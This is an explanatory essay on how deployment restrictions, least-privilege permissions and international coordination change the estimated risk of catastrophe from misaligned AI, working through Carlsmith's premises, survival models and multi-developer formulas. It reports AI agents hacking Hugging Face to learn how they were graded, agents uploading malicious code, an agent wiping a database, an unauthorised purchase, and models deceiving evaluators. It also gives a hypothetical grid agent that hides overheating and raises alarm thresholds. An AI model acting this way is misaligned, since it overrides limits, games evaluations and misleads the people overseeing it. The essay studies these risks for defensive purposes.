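# How deployment restrictions and international coordination affect the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI

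## What has to go wrong before a misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe?

Companies train general-purpose AI systems on large amounts of data and then on feedback. Nobody specifies everything the finished system will do, so some of its behaviour surprises its makers. So far the surprises have mostly been embarrassing or expensive. Many researchers worry that a much more capable system could go wrong in a similar way and that humanity would not recover. Others find this far-fetched, or expect that people would stop such a system long before it did that much harm.

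A misaligned AI can do harm only through access that people give it or fail to deny it, and only if nobody stops it in time. The risk therefore depends not just on how well AI systems are trained, but also on what limits people place on their use and whether rival firms and states can agree to hold back when each would gain by continuing.

### Four terms

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The developer may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect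 a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment is different from misuse, where the system does exactly what a criminal asks.

Deployment means putting a system to use. It can be public, as with a chatbot anyone can use, or restricted to selected customers, such as a few security firms. It can also be internal, meaning the developer's own staff use the system, perhaps to write code for its successor, before or without releasing it. Outsiders rarely see internal deployment, but it may matter most. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts AI laboratories first among the adopters of concern, because they face little regulation and little stops them from using their newest model at once.

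The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside effective human control, where regaining control is very costly or impossible. An example would be a system that had copied itself to servers around the world and kept running however often its developer shut down the original. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes a coding system that wiped a company's database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes that case because control was easy to regain.

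Misalignment may not always lead to loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people might also control an unaligned one with sufficient safety measures. It adds that researchers dispute whether any measures could be sufficient for a highly capable system.

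An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would count, and most writers would also count a world in which people lived on but could never again decide anything important. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that humans can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world where AI systems hold political power but people still largely run their own lives, so under its definition humanity could permanently lose control without an existential catastrophe.

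### From a flawed system to a catastrophe

Several things have to happen in between. The table sets them out in order, with the places where people could break the chain.

| What has to happen | What deployment limits can do | What coordination can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a capable, misaligned system | Nothing | Developers or states agree not to build it yet |
| Someone puts it to use | Keep it from some or all users, staff included | Make rivals hold back too, so that waiting does not simply hand them the market |
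| It gains access to things that matter | Deny it the internet, money or control of critical systems | Stop competitors from dropping these limits to save time |
| It acts harmfully | Monitor its actions and block the dangerous ones | Spread warnings about what to look for |
| The harm spreads | Keep systems apart, so that one failure does not set off others | Get firms and states to report incidents to each other quickly |
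| Nobody stops it | Keep a working way to shut it down | Let countries act together against copies running abroad |

Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions that cover much of what has to go wrong. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A model deployed as a customer service chatbot has few such opportunities, but the same model with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself or copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Joseph Carlsmith assigns a probability to each step of a similar chain in his argument about power-seeking AI. Bengio and colleagues also point to the pressure on companies to economise on safeguards when these take time or money, so competition can affect a decision that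 looks purely technical.

AI systems can complete several of the steps toward a catastrophe without causing one. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. The systems existed, someone was running them, they gained access, and they did harm, but the harm did not spread into anything like a catastrophe. Because this happened during testing, a rule that governed only public release would not have applied.

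*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sorts the ways a dangerous system could come into use by what its developers knew and wanted. There may be no single team mainly responsible for the system. If there is one, it may not realize that the system is too powerful to stop, or that it is misaligned. The system may also be deployed against the team's will, or the team may know the danger and deploy it anyway. A ban on release restrains teams that would knowingly deploy a dangerous system. It does much less to stop teams that sincerely believe their system is safe, unless someone else has to check.

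The chain also describes sudden failures better than gradual ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts an overt AI takeover with a gradual build-up of AI-induced harms that weaken economic and political structures until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat "passive" loss of control as a separate case, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control gradually weakens. In such cases, there may be no point at which an operator clearly should have shut a system down, and restricting any one system probably achieves little.

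### Three degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues propose a scale based on whether anyone can still stop the harm. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fell under at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that gave enough detail for a cost estimate. They placed each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the system from doing more and by halting what it has already started.

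The lowest level on the scale is *deviation*, which does minor damage and is easy to stop. Examples include the wiped database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a United States government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. They do not consider anything below that limit to be loss of control.

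*Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can still contain, possibly at great cost. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, though the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. *Strict loss of control* covers harm that is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

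Of the 12 scenarios, 8 were bounded and 4 were strict. The bounded scenarios were two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, and one each of large-scale war, cyberattack, economic disruption and human manipulation. All four strict scenarios ended in extinction. Costs across the 12 scenarios ranged from about $30 billion to about $550 trillion.

This is a count of what people have written down, so it doesn't estimate how likely any outcome is. The measurements are also rough, since half the cost estimates are the researchers' own back-of-the-envelope calculations. A bigger problem is that they used the same cost figure for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on a single diagonal line. The graph therefore can't show a disaster that is terrible but easy to halt, which is the kind of case a government would want to identify.

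Even so, the main result suggests that humanity could still contain most of the failures people have described in detail. If that is roughly right, the worst outcome can still be avoided after a misaligned system has escaped its operators' control, so preparation for that stage is worth funding. A bounded event could still be as severe as a pandemic that kills millions, and Stix and colleagues warn that it may cascade into a strict one. They also observe that strict loss of control could start in one country and reach all of them, which gives every state a reason to care what the others deploy.

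### Risk that builds up over time

The chain describes one system going wrong once, but many systems run for years, so even a small risk accumulates over time. The usual tool for this is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard rate is 1 percent a month. Adding up the twelve months of a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in that year is then

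P = 1 − exp(−H) = 1 − exp(−0.12) ≈ 0.113

or about 11 percent. Here exp(−H) is the chance of getting through the year unharmed. The answer comes out slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can strike in December only if none struck from January to November. Over one year the correction is tiny. Over ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2, which is too large to be a probability at all, while P is about 70 percent.

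H depends on both the monthly danger and the length of the dangerous period. A safeguard that halves the monthly danger but doubles the length of the dangerous period leaves H unchanged.

### What people disagree about

Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy us. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals. Any one of these would be enough, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is about which of them people expect to hold.

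The AI Futures Project thinks the outcome ultimately depends on whether AI has the right goals. It expects AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. It values monitoring and limits on access mainly because they give people more time to work on alignment while AI is still close to human level. After that, it argues, ordinary security stops working. It compares the problem to espionage, where even an intelligence agency with excellent computer security has to worry about whether its own employees are spies, because no security is good enough to make their loyalty irrelevant.

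The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing but deny that capability must turn into power. They argue that organisations can audit systems, monitor them, limit their access to what a task needs, and build in automatic cut-offs. A system would also have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so one that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. They regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem.

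That argument depends on systems having to earn access. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters set the pace, rather than cautious hospitals, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly with little involvement from their institutions. The Hugging Face incident also poses a problem for the argument, since nobody had decided to trust those agents with that kind of access. But one remedy is better containment, which Narayanan and Kapoor would have recommended anyway.

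Some people doubt the danger itself. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that the alignment problem was real and unsolved, but judged that dangerous systems were a distant prospect and other harms were more urgent. It argued partly that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, a claim that no longer holds. Other doubts do not depend on the state of the technology. Some respondents to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought worry about rogue AI distracts from slower structural harms, such as inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the standard arguments support the belief that a dangerous system would be catastrophically hard to turn off.

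Experiments have not settled the question. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The most common weakness was that the tests did not resemble real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could ever run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties.

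## How much of the estimated risk depends on deployment and coordination?

Experiments have not produced a probability of catastrophe, so people who want one usually split the catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities. These judgments are opinions, but the method is useful for showing what a restriction would have to change, and by how much, to change the total.

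### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. He argues that an APS system with a faulty goal may try to take power from people, because power helps with almost any goal.

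| Premise (by 2070) | His credence, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
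| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's six premises together give a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. A reader who now accepts the first two premises as true would get about 10 percent from the other four.

Deployment most obviously affects the fourth premise, but it also affects the third. Carlsmith requires a system to be safe only in the situations it will actually face, not in every imaginable one. A system that would seize cloud servers if it could reach them might never seek power if it can only send text to one laboratory. Limiting the situations a system faces can therefore make a safe system easier to build without improving its goals.

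Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate also already assumes rather poor international coordination. He puts the fourth premise as high as 65 percent partly because he is pessimistic about such coordination, citing climate change.

### Why would anyone deploy a flawed system?

A dangerous technology doesn't have to cause many accidents, because people may refuse to use it. Carlsmith points out that people would not fly if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, and a household robot that killed cats would not sell. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith therefore does not expect anyone to knowingly release a system that visibly misbehaves. He worries about a system that does excellent work in every test and would seek power only in circumstances that the tests left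 out.

In his account, the decision depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose. Their beliefs can be wrong because they didn't look very hard, had poor tools, or relied on tests that differ from real use. They may also not take this kind of failure seriously if they have never seen it. More unusually, the system may have behaved well in order to get deployed.

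The gains from deploying an AI system include profit, prestige, power for a company or country, cures for diseases and the excitement of discovery. A developer may also feel it has to keep up with a rival, or deploy before a worse rival does. Many of these gains arrive even if the system is flawed. It might earn money for years before doing anything wrong, and its owners might expect to contain any trouble. The deterrents include lawsuits, regulation, damage to the company's reputation, danger to the decision-makers and their families, and concern for everyone else.

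Carlsmith then singles out four risk factors. One is competition combined with externalities, meaning costs that fall on outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm makes $10 billion if a system works, and that there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing the firm $100 billion and everyone else $10 trillion. The firm's expected gain is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = $8.9 billion

so it deploys. Counting the expected loss to everyone else, which is $100 billion, the decision is terrible. Nobody in this example has misjudged the odds, so better information would not help. Liability or a binding rule might. Competition makes matters worse, since a firm that would have liked to spend longer on safety may fear losing its lead.

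The number of actors matters because some will be less cautious than others, and the least cautious may also move fastest if safety work takes resources away from other work.

Useful AI systems add to the risk because people find it hard to refuse to use them. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people, which work in a laboratory for food and entertainment. If there is a pandemic and the chimpanzees can design a vaccine, somebody will ask them to. Others will use them to win elections or beat competitors, and each new use gives the chimpanzees another chance to take something for themselves.

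The remaining factor is deception, which weakens the evidence everyone else relies on. Adults easily catch children lying, but that doesn't mean they could catch someone much cleverer than themselves.

Carlsmith doesn't think a race to the bottom is inevitable. Drug companies also gain by being first, yet regulation, legal liability and market pressure seem to have stopped them from abandoning safety. It is unclear whether AI will get comparable rules in time.

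### Changing one premise

Suppose a rule keeps risky systems away from the open internet and from critical infrastructure, and that this halves the fourth premise, from 65 to 32.5 percent. The total becomes

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.325 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percent. Halving any other premise would have had exactly the same effect. For this reason nobody can say what share of the 5 percent comes from deployment and what share from bad training. In a product, removing any one factor removes everything. A sensible comparison has to be between policies: how far could each one realistically move a premise, and at what cost? Carlsmith's numbers do not settle that.

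A single policy may also change the probability of several premises, so adjusting only one means assuming that the policy doesn't affect the rest. If the same rule made failures easier to contain, so that the fifth premise fell from 40 to 30 percent, the total would drop to 1.9 percent. But with fewer small accidents, governments might be less prepared for a large one. If that raised the fifth premise to 60 percent, the total would be 3.9 percent, and the rule would have removed a quarter of the risk instead of half.

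### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues work from the other end, with their four ways to survive: a technical barrier, a ban, harmless goals and oversight. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so

P(doom) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban, given no barrier) × P(bad goals, given neither) × P(oversight fails, given all of that)

A strong optimist who gives each of the four safeguards a 90 percent chance of holding, if the ones before it have failed, gets a risk of catastrophe of 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent. A pessimist who gives each one 10 percent gets 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable. They point out that even someone who is 80 percent sure that a barrier or a ban will hold has to be at least 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight will work if both fail, to keep the total risk at or below 5 percent.

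The value of a ban depends heavily on how much one trusts other ways of avoiding catastrophe. For the pessimist, each ten-point increase in confidence in a ban lowers the total risk by about seven percentage points, so going from 10 to 50 percent confidence lowers the risk from 66 to 36 percent. If the strong optimist had no confidence in a ban, the risk would rise only from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Two people can therefore agree on whether a ban would work and still disagree on whether it is worth pursuing.

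Cappelen and colleagues are not very hopeful about a ban. People disagree about the danger, AI is tempting, and each developer would collect most of the rewards of continuing while everyone shares the risk. They suggest that governments might come to support a ban through reflection, persuasion by AI systems, or accidents. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. An accident is more likely to produce a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no simple adjustment would have prevented it.

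Preventing an accident could make a later catastrophe more likely. In one of their scenarios, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and a stronger system that can evade the same technology destroys humanity in 2040. They recommend preparing to make political use of accidents and near misses, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing any particular one may hardly change the chance of a ban. In this scenario, a public account of how close the city came to destruction might have prompted intervention without any deaths.

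Limits on deployed systems belong mostly to the oversight story, about which Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic for a different reason. Human supervisors, monitoring software and shutdown switches all have some chance of failing, and even a small chance in any given period accumulates over the few thousand years they consider. Success may not last either, because developers who have made one generation of systems safe tend to build a more powerful one. These objections are much weaker if oversight only has to hold for a decade or two while researchers work on alignment. Because of the long time frame, these totals are also not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

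### Uncoordinated, unaware, unwilling or willing

Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* gives no such probabilities, but it sorts deployments by what the developers knew and wanted, which helps show which premise or safeguard a given policy would affect. The scheme covers systems that would change the world at least as much as humanity has, that no group of people could stop, and whose effects humanity could not survive. To classify a deployment, one goes through a list of questions in order and stops at the first yes.

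| Question | If yes, the developers were | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there no single team mainly responsible? | Uncoordinated | One group runs a powerful system, another publishes an algorithm, and the system uses it to gain an ability it lacked | Assess what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination |
| Did the team fail to see that the system would be unstoppable? | Unaware of its power | A system becomes far more capable after release and its makers don't notice | Better science for recognising such power, even when the system's behaviour hides it |
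| Did the team fail to see that it was misaligned? | Unaware of its misalignment | A team releases a system it knows to be powerful, hoping to do good | Better methods of alignment, and tests that work on deceptive systems |
| Did it happen without the team's permission? | Unwilling | Hackers steal the system, or it finds its own way out | Security, and controls on later use |
| None of the above | Willing | The developers are malicious, don't care, or have accepted a bad argument | Keep reckless people from building or deploying such systems |

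Requiring a licence to deploy can restrain willing developers and, with outside testing, some unaware ones, but it would do little about theft. The uncoordinated case is even harder to regulate, because each group's decision might pass any reasonable test on its own. *ARCHES* compares it to pollution, which builds up from many small contributions. A regulator would have to examine how systems and published research combine, a much bigger job than approving products one at a time.

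A system that was safe when its developers released it may later become dangerous for reasons that no test before release would detect. For example, Critch and Krueger note that a war could damage humanity's capacity to respond so badly that people could no longer survive a system they had previously managed.

Coordination affects more of the risks in the table than a deployment rule does. *ARCHES* argues that teams in a race have less time to find out how powerful or misaligned a system is, and find it harder to secure their systems. A losing military might even deploy a dangerous system on purpose. Slowing the race should therefore reduce several kinds of failure, though nobody knows by how much.

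### Why the number of developers matters

Suppose that n developers each have the same independent chance p of making a catastrophic deployment. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does not is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226, or about 23 percent. With twenty developers, it is 64 percent. To bring the total for five developers down to 5 percent, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 1 percent.

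The formula gives a reason to prefer a common rule to restraint by one developer. If one of the five developers eliminates its risk and the others change nothing, the total risk falls only from 23 to 19 percent. If a common rule halves the risk at all five, the total falls to 12 percent. Averages can also mislead. Four careful developers at 1 percent and one reckless one at 20 percent have an average risk just under 5 percent, but the total is still 23 percent, nearly all of it from the reckless developer. A rule that this developer can ignore would therefore do little to reduce the total, however well the other four behave.

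AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI risk, describes a period in which many actors can deploy dangerous AI and few know how to make it safe. Its proposals match the terms of the formula fairly well. Slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities lowers n. Penalties, better information about the risks and credible assurances between rivals lower p. Faster safety research shortens the period, which matters because the chance applies again every year. If five developers each have a 1 percent chance per year, their combined chance over ten years is about 39 percent.

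This can happen even when no one is greedy or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a certain step alone, and each must judge whether it would do good. If the step is in fact harmful, most members may see that, but the most optimistic one may not and can take it anyway. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so, thinking that a few could do little harm.

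In their model the true value of the step is V, and each member's estimate is V plus an independent random error with cumulative distribution F. When V is negative, the chance that a given member wrongly thinks the step worthwhile is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of N members does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as before. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 percent. With four members, the chance that somebody goes ahead is already about 50 percent.

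Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The members can share what they know. Each can also become more cautious by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if they estimate the step's value at above 1, while someone acting alone could act on any estimate above 0. For an AI company, this would mean trusting its own safety tests less if several rivals with similar systems had decided to wait. The members can also defer to a law or a vote. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for it the next year.

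One objection to deferring to others is that much progress has come from people who didn't. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection seems weaker for AI systems that could cause an existential catastrophe, because the catastrophe would be irreversible, whereas a company that wrongly holds back a safe system can release it later.

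The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If every state has to ratify a treaty before it takes effect, one state's mistaken refusal can block a good agreement.

All these figures assume that developers make independent mistakes, which is doubtful. If all five used the same safety method with the same hidden flaw, they would succeed or fail together and the total would be 5 percent instead of 23. The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a one in four chance that alignment is hard, in which case each developer has a 20 percent chance of disaster, and that otherwise none has any. Each developer's overall risk is still 5 percent, but the total is

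0.25 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.17

or 17 percent. So shared mistakes make it less likely that somebody fails, given the same p. They also make it more likely that everyone fails at once, which would leave no trustworthy AI systems to help with the rest. Competition creates a different kind of dependence. If one firm's shortcuts push the others to take shortcuts too, p itself goes up, and an estimate that treated each firm separately would be too low.

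### How far to trust the multiplication

Dependence is a problem for the other models as well. Someone who gives even odds to the pessimist and the strong optimist of Cappelen and colleagues would put the chance that any one safeguard fails at 50 percent, and multiplying four such chances gives 6.25 percent. The correct figure is the average of the pessimist's 65.61 percent and the optimist's 0.01 percent, or about 33 percent. Multiplying gives too low a figure because the failure of one safeguard is evidence that the pessimist is right about the others. Once the first has failed, the chance that the second fails too rises from 50 to 82 percent.

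The formula is sound because it uses the chance of each failure given the failures before it, but people find those chances hard to judge. Carlsmith has the same worry about his own argument, because it may be hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier premises were true.

Both models also omit some possibilities, which biases their estimates in opposite directions. Carlsmith's premises do not cover a dangerous system that escapes before anyone chooses to deploy it, or one that someone builds out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also does not count misuse, or catastrophes from misaligned systems that never seek power. His 5 percent is therefore a lower bound on the risk, if one accepts his credences. Cappelen and colleagues list ways to survive, so any they miss would make their risk estimate too high. They mention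 a few candidates, such as several misaligned systems holding each other in check, but doubt that these would justify strong optimism.

The inputs are very uncertain. When Carlsmith used low and high probabilities for his premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he later thought should be nearer 4. The closeness of their estimates isn't strong confirmation, because Shah used the same six premises and would share any bias built into them.

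Some critics think that splitting an argument into more premises biases the total probability downward, because most people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90 percent will give six practically certain premises a joint probability of at most 53 percent, and twelve at most 28 percent. Carlsmith cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith replies that some events really do have many preconditions, and that short arguments can bias estimates upward by hiding them. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. But he had already settled on his answer by then, and he does not claim that the test proves much.

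Whether a chain of premises ends in disaster or safety may affect the risk estimate more than the number of premises does. Carlsmith's premises all lead to disaster, so doubt about any of them lowers the estimated risk. Cappelen and colleagues write about survival, but they also multiply the probabilities of failures, so doubt lowers their estimate too. The many-developers formula ends in safety, which requires every developer to avoid a catastrophe for as long as the danger lasts. Someone who hesitates to call any one developer 99 percent safe will get a high risk from that formula. Carlsmith did restate his argument as a series of ways things might turn out fine, and got about 95 percent for safety. But he did so by negating the same premises, so he never had to estimate how likely it is that every developer in the world holds back.

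## Does limiting what an AI may do limit the harm it can cause?

A company that buys an AI system has little control over how the developer trained it, but it can decide whether the system gets a company credit card. Such decisions can affect whether a misaligned system does serious damage and whether that damage then grows until nobody can contain it, which are two steps in Carlsmith's chain. Apollo Research has built a framework for making these decisions.

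### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably prevent loss of control by identifying dangerous capabilities and holding back any system that has them. Experts disagree about which capabilities matter and what each one consists of. For example, they dispute whether a system needs to be able to copy itself to survive on its own in the world. They also don't know how much of a capability is too much. Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent was based on how much a system had already sped up AI development. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control. Two capabilities might also be harmless separately but dangerous together, and separate thresholds would miss this. Propensities, meaning what a system tends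 to do in real use, are no easier to specify.

The framework therefore deals with a system's circumstances, which an operator can check. An electricity company may not know whether its AI is capable of deception, but it can find out whether the AI has a password for the control room.

An AI's *deployment context* is its task together with its setting. An AI that transcribes old documents in a military archive and one that helps select targets share a broad setting, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. A malfunction there would probably do severe harm, and events are so complex and fast that the harm could spread before anyone reacted. The malfunction isn't necessarily more likely than elsewhere. Stix and colleagues' initial list of high-stakes settings is critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They advise operators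 to decide whether a context is high-stakes, then work out how a failure could spread to connected systems, including ones that don't use AI. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

An *affordance* is a resource or channel through which an AI system can affect the world, and a *permission* is authorisation to use it in a given way. For example, a system with access to a social media site might have permission to read it but not to post. Permission to post would be useless without access to the site.

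Stix and colleagues say that an operator should ask whether the task requires each affordance. The operator should then list everything the affordance makes possible, including unintended uses, and use permissions to rule out as many unneeded uses as possible. For each permission, the operator should grant the minimum and consider how much oversight is lost. For example, a system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without the user knowing. For both affordances and permissions, the operator should also consider whether a capable system could persuade someone to grant it more.

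One worked example is an assistant that manages someone's email. It starts with internet access, the user's calendar and files, and permission to send and delete messages. It doesn't need the internet to answer email, so the user removes that access. Archiving can replace deleting, because it does the same job and the user can undo it. The assistant could attach any file on the computer to a message, so the user either gives it access to a single folder or approves each message before it goes out. The assistant only needs to see which hours are free on the calendar. Some restrictions make the assistant less useful. If it sees only the current conversation, it can't leak the rest of the inbox, but it also can't look up what a correspondent wrote last year.

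Bengio and colleagues name three similar factors: criticality, access and permissions. Access corresponds to affordances. Criticality is the importance of whatever the AI interacts with. It covers much of the deployment context but could miss an unimportant system connected to important ones, such as a meeting-scheduling tool on the same network as a power station's turbines. The two lists broadly agree, but this is not independent confirmation, because Charlotte Stix also belonged to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report.

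### The same fault with and without authority

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to watch its transformers. In training, the developer rewarded the agent for keeping the number of alarms low, because alarms usually meant trouble. The agent has learned to keep alarms low whether or not the equipment is healthy. Nobody noticed in testing, because there the equipment was healthy whenever alarms were low.

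At first the agent has read-only access to temperatures and loads, and writes a daily report. During a heatwave a transformer starts to overheat, and the agent leaves this out of its report. But it can't disable the company's own alarms, so one goes off in the control room and an engineer sends a crew. The worst likely outcome is the loss of a transformer because the engineers had come to rely on the report and reacted late.

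Now suppose the company lets the agent control the equipment, including the alarm settings. The agent raises the temperature at which the alarm goes off. The transformer fails without warning and its load moves to neighbouring transformers, where the agent has also raised the alarm temperature, and they fail too. Engineers then have to lock the agent out and restore power by hand, with settings they can no longer trust.

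Stix and colleagues value electricity that customers need but don't get at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. If this company normally delivers 10 million megawatt-hours a year and loses 15 percent of one week's supply, the shortfall is about 29,000 megawatt-hours, which costs about $290 million at the lower price. That is well below their $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control. Their method puts the cost of a three-month shortfall of 5 to 15 percent across the European Union and the United States at $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion. A failure at one company could become a disaster on that scale if it spread through the grid, or if hundreds of companies ran the same agent with the same authority.

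Some intermediate arrangements are useful. The agent could propose changes for an engineer to approve, though an engineer who approves two hundred a day will probably stop reading them. The company could also keep a separate mechanical cut-out that the agent can't alter.

The agent is equally misaligned throughout the example. The limits reduce the damage from misalignment but don't make misalignment less likely. Even read-only access isn't completely safe, because people act on what the agent writes, and an agent that could also send email might send the grid's layout to outsiders.

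### Least privilege

The *principle of least privilege*, a long-standing term in computer security, means giving users and programs only the access their work requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts it first among ten principles for managing AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the paper, including staff of the leading AI companies.

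*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which the principle applies to an AI agent. The operator at the electricity company would have to decide which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool it has picked, which transformer it may use the tool on, how much data the tool may return, and how much of the agent's authority it may hand to a helper agent.

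Companies used to set employees' access by job because issuing new credentials for every task took too much time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this limitation no longer applies, since an agent's task arrives as text and software can immediately work out the necessary permissions. It adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. But a capable agent may gain access without that credential, as the OpenAI agents did when they reached the internet during an evaluation. The wording of a task can also be ambiguous, and an attacker may phrase a request so that it covers more than the user meant.

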